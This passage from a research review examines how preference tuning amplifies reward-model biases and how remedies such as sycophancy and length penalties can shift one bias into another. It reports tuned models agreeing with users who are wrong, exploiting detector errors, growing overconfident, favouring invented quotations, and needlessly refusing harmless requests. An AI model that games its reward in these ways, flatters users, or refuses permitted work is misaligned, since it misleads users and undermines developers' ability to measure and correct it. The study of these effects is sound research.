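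Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference tuning from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user is wrong, they subtract an amount λ from the score of every agreeing answer. Tuning then multiplies the probability of such an answer by e^{β(r−λ)} instead of e^{βr}, before rescaling.

As before, let p be the base policy's rate of agreement, m₁ the average of e^{βr} among agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among corrections. The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^{−βλ} and leaves m₀ unchanged, so the tuned policy's rate of agreement is

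$$\frac{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda}\,m_1}{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda}\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals p when e^{−βλ}m₁ = m₀. Taking logarithms gives the penalty:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, tuning does not increase agreement in the first place, and the penalty is zero.

In the muscle example, every correction scores 0 and every agreeing answer scores 0.5, so m₀ = 1 and m₁ = e^{0.5β}. The logarithm of m₁/m₀ is 0.5β, and dividing by β gives a penalty of 0.5 at any optimisation pressure. The penalty makes the scores of agreeing answers and corrections equal, so the policy agrees 30% of the time, as it did before tuning.

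When scores vary within each group, the average gap can be a poor guide to the right penalty. In the earlier example with polite and crude flattery, agreeing answers score lower than corrections on average. The formula still gives a penalty of about 1.0 points at β = 1, because m₁ gives most weight to the polite flattery.

The penalty reduces the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor. It therefore changes how often the policy corrects the user but not the relative probabilities of different corrections, so tuning can still favour the clearest ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the penalised policy is closest to the ordinary tuned policy in KL divergence. They also describe a version that needs less computation because it uses one λ for all prompts, but it holds agreement steady only on average, not on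 each prompt.

At the base rate, the policy still endorses the muscle myth 30% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning had already made agreement very common in the small open models that Yang and colleagues studied, so a penalty that only prevents amplification would leave most of that agreement. A larger penalty would reduce it further. With λ = 1 and β = 8, the policy in the example would agree less than 1% of the time.

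Any version of this remedy must reliably detect both when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Otherwise, it will penalise answers that rightly agree. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a judge model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. They warn that users often only imply their views, that soft endorsement can look like neutrality, and that the model being trained may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

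Even a fairly good detector could fail under strong optimisation. Suppose it misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps those that accept the user's premise without saying so. These answers keep their half-point advantage. At β = 1 this has little effect, and the policy agrees 31% of the time. At β = 8 it agrees 73% of the time, and most of its answers are the kind the detector misses.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar penalty in practice. They trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its output from the reward model's score. They used best-of-N, with N up to 32, to choose a chatbot's feedback on 300 poems. With the reward model UltraRM, the feedback chosen by the original score became more sycophantic as N grew, while the feedback chosen by the corrected score became less sycophantic. With another reward model, Starling-RM,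 the original score already reduced sycophancy, and the correction reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the chosen feedback was otherwise good. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their formula in training, and they consider its effect on the other benefits of tuning the more important open question.

### Limiting the policy

Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO adds a length penalty to the training loss. In the ideal case, it gives the same policy as subtracting a fixed amount per token from the implicit reward. The large improvements Park and colleagues found at matched lengths came from comparing models trained with different KL penalties. Lamparth and colleagues compared runs that differed only in the length penalty. In one setting on the Reddit summaries, the length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called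 the fall statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each win rate comes from one run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs.

A developer can also optimise less, by using a smaller β, a smaller N or fewer training steps. This needs no list of suspected biases, and it limits the growth of those nobody has noticed. But it limits improvements just as much. If clear explanations had the same half-point advantage and 30% starting share as agreement with the muscle myth, cutting β from 8 to 1 would reduce the share of each from 96% to 41%. Weaker optimisation also slows the growth of a bias that the reward favours but does not reverse it.

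### What a length penalty did to confidence

Removing the reward for one feature can change others because features tend to occur together. A hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" adds words, so a length penalty favors answers without it. Reward models also tend to score unhedged answers higher, so the penalty adds to an existing pressure to sound certain.

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution. To look for it, they tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four models at each setting. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, where the model also had to state its confidence. To test for sycophancy, they asked the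 models another set of questions and challenged their answers with a version of "Are you sure?"

| Measure | Before tuning | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
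| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at the higher penalty, the models were wrong more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident, and their stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have missed these problems. Tuning without the penalty caused none of them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

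Accuracy falls much more than confidence rises, and the experiment does not show why. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the results as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. They did not check whether the reward model rewarded confidence more in the tuned models' answers, or whether those answers contained fewer hedges. The penalty may have harmed factual recall in some other way and raised confidence slightly as a side effect. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

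Other evidence makes it plausible that a policy which can no longer gain reward from length will exploit the reward model's other flaws instead. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same reward model by rewriting answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a leading judge model disfavoured, including invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words.

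Miao and colleagues (2025) tried a length penalty with PPO on three larger models and a different reward model. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was needless refusals. They did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty, so this is weaker evidence than the GRPO experiment. If the penalty caused the refusals, its side effect was excessive caution instead of excessive confidence, which would make side effects hard to predict from the remedy alone.

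Length and sycophancy are also linked, at least in personal advice. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom other users had judged at fault. Answers that endorsed the user were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and post. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement in such conversations. The GRPO experiment did not test this, because its sycophancy test used factual questions.

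Changing the data can cause the same kind of problem. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave some preference pairs more weight and others less so that a reward model would do better on the style tests in RM-Bench. The new reward model's accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on one set of easy questions about harmless requests. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Reducing the weight of those pairs weakened the preference for length but also removed evidence that refusing a harmless request is bad.

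### Why can't a fixed test set settle the question?

Lamparth and colleagues classify remedies by comparing a policy tuned on the original reward with one tuned on the corrected reward. They check how true quality differs between the two and whether any spurious feature other than the target differs.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
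| Rises | Successful removal | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

One paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish between successful removal of a bias, improvement with a side effect, substitution of another bias, and overcorrection. This holds even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer.

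A simplified version of the proof uses three features: length, confidence and accuracy. Each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Only accuracy matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The features are unrelated in the test set, so removing length from the reward works there as intended. The corrected score no longer depends on length, and it depends on confidence and accuracy as much as before.

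A remedy's effect on a policy depends on how the features covary in the base policy's answers. Exact tuning shifts the average of each feature by β times the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence and average accuracy by −β times their respective covariances with length. The table shows four base policies for which this remedy has different outcomes.

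| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5β | +0.5β | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5β | −0.1β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

In the third row, for example, the base policy's longer answers tend to be less confident and slightly more accurate. Rewarding length held confidence down, so removing that reward raises confidence and somewhat lowers accuracy. All four rows use the same test set and the same two reward models, so each test score is the same in every row. Adding questions or features to the test set would not reveal the difference between rows, because it lies in the base policy.

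In the second and third cases of the published proof, length and the second spurious feature have a positive covariance, so the second feature becomes *less* common when the developer removes the reward for length. The definition includes changes in either direction, so it covers some cases that few people would describe as a bias moving elsewhere. However, the table shows that the argument also works when the second feature increases.

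Test scores can still be useful evidence despite the theorem, but they are not sufficient as proof. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Lamparth and colleagues report that accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the reward models worked under best-of-N, and 0.61 under PPO. However, reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of noticeably different quality.

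Measuring the tuned policies resolves the ambiguity. Lamparth and colleagues prove this too, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, because the categories depend only on how quality and the spurious features differ between the two policies. If the test answers come from the base policy, a developer who knows β can also estimate the result by reweighting them with e^{βr}. This estimate is poor when tuning favours answers that the base policy rarely produces.

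Measuring the policies is harder in practice than the theorem suggests. It requires a good measure of true quality, and developers use preference tuning because they lack one. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty looked harmless on MMLU but seriously damaging on TriviaQA. Every feature will also change at least slightly between two training runs, so the developer has to decide how large a change counts.

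If quality falls and no other tracked feature moves, the developer can try weaker versions of the remedy. If subtracting the whole estimated length bonus makes answers worse than they were originally, but subtracting half of it makes them better, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction also makes answers worse, length was probably carrying real information about quality.

### A correction that passed its own test

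Lamparth and colleagues retested post-hoc calibration on five reward models, using each to choose the best of 64 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across prompts, but not among answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, three reward models that had favoured longer answers to the same prompt now favoured shorter ones. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers after calibration, including two that had slightly favoured shorter ones before.

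This probably happens because the method uses a single curve for all prompts. Suppose scores rise by 1 point per 100 words across the collection, but by only 0.4 points among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve then penalises longer answers by 0.6 points per 100 words when best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. In maths, the error may be in the opposite direction. If harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, the curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it gives longer solutions a bonus.

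The next table compares answers chosen with calibrated scores against those chosen with the original scores. A win rate below 50% means calibration made the choices worse.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Maths accuracy, original scores | Maths accuracy, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
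| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

Most of the differences are small, and the strength of the correction was the same for every reward model, so adjusting it for each one might have helped. The results do not contradict the gains that Huang and colleagues found with DPO, using other policies and reward models. But the correlation across prompts, the statistic that calibration improves most, did not predict which reward models would choose better answers afterwards. Removing the length direction with a probe improved the win rate for four of the five reward models and lowered it to 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama.

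### What did 30 published works measure?

None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey reports enough evidence to show that a remedy removed a bias without side effects. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. The evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 retest, and one of the two is the probe method that three of the same researchers had helped develop. Another twelve report better policies but do not track enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen do not isolate the remedy's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

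So most of these remedies have not failed, and some may work as intended. The gap in the evidence matters because it includes the features most likely to change. Many of the works try to reduce length bias, but none measured the tuned policy's confidence. A few tracked something besides quality, usually length. One also checked refusals, and its remedy made the selected answers refuse harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often.

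The clearest demonstration of substitution is still the GRPO experiment, which used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Nobody has shown how often length penalties have this effect in large production models, or whether penalties on agreement or formatting cause similar shifts. Even a thorough test covers only the features that someone thought to measure. After a remedy, a policy could start inventing quotations without any change in length, confidence or sycophancy.
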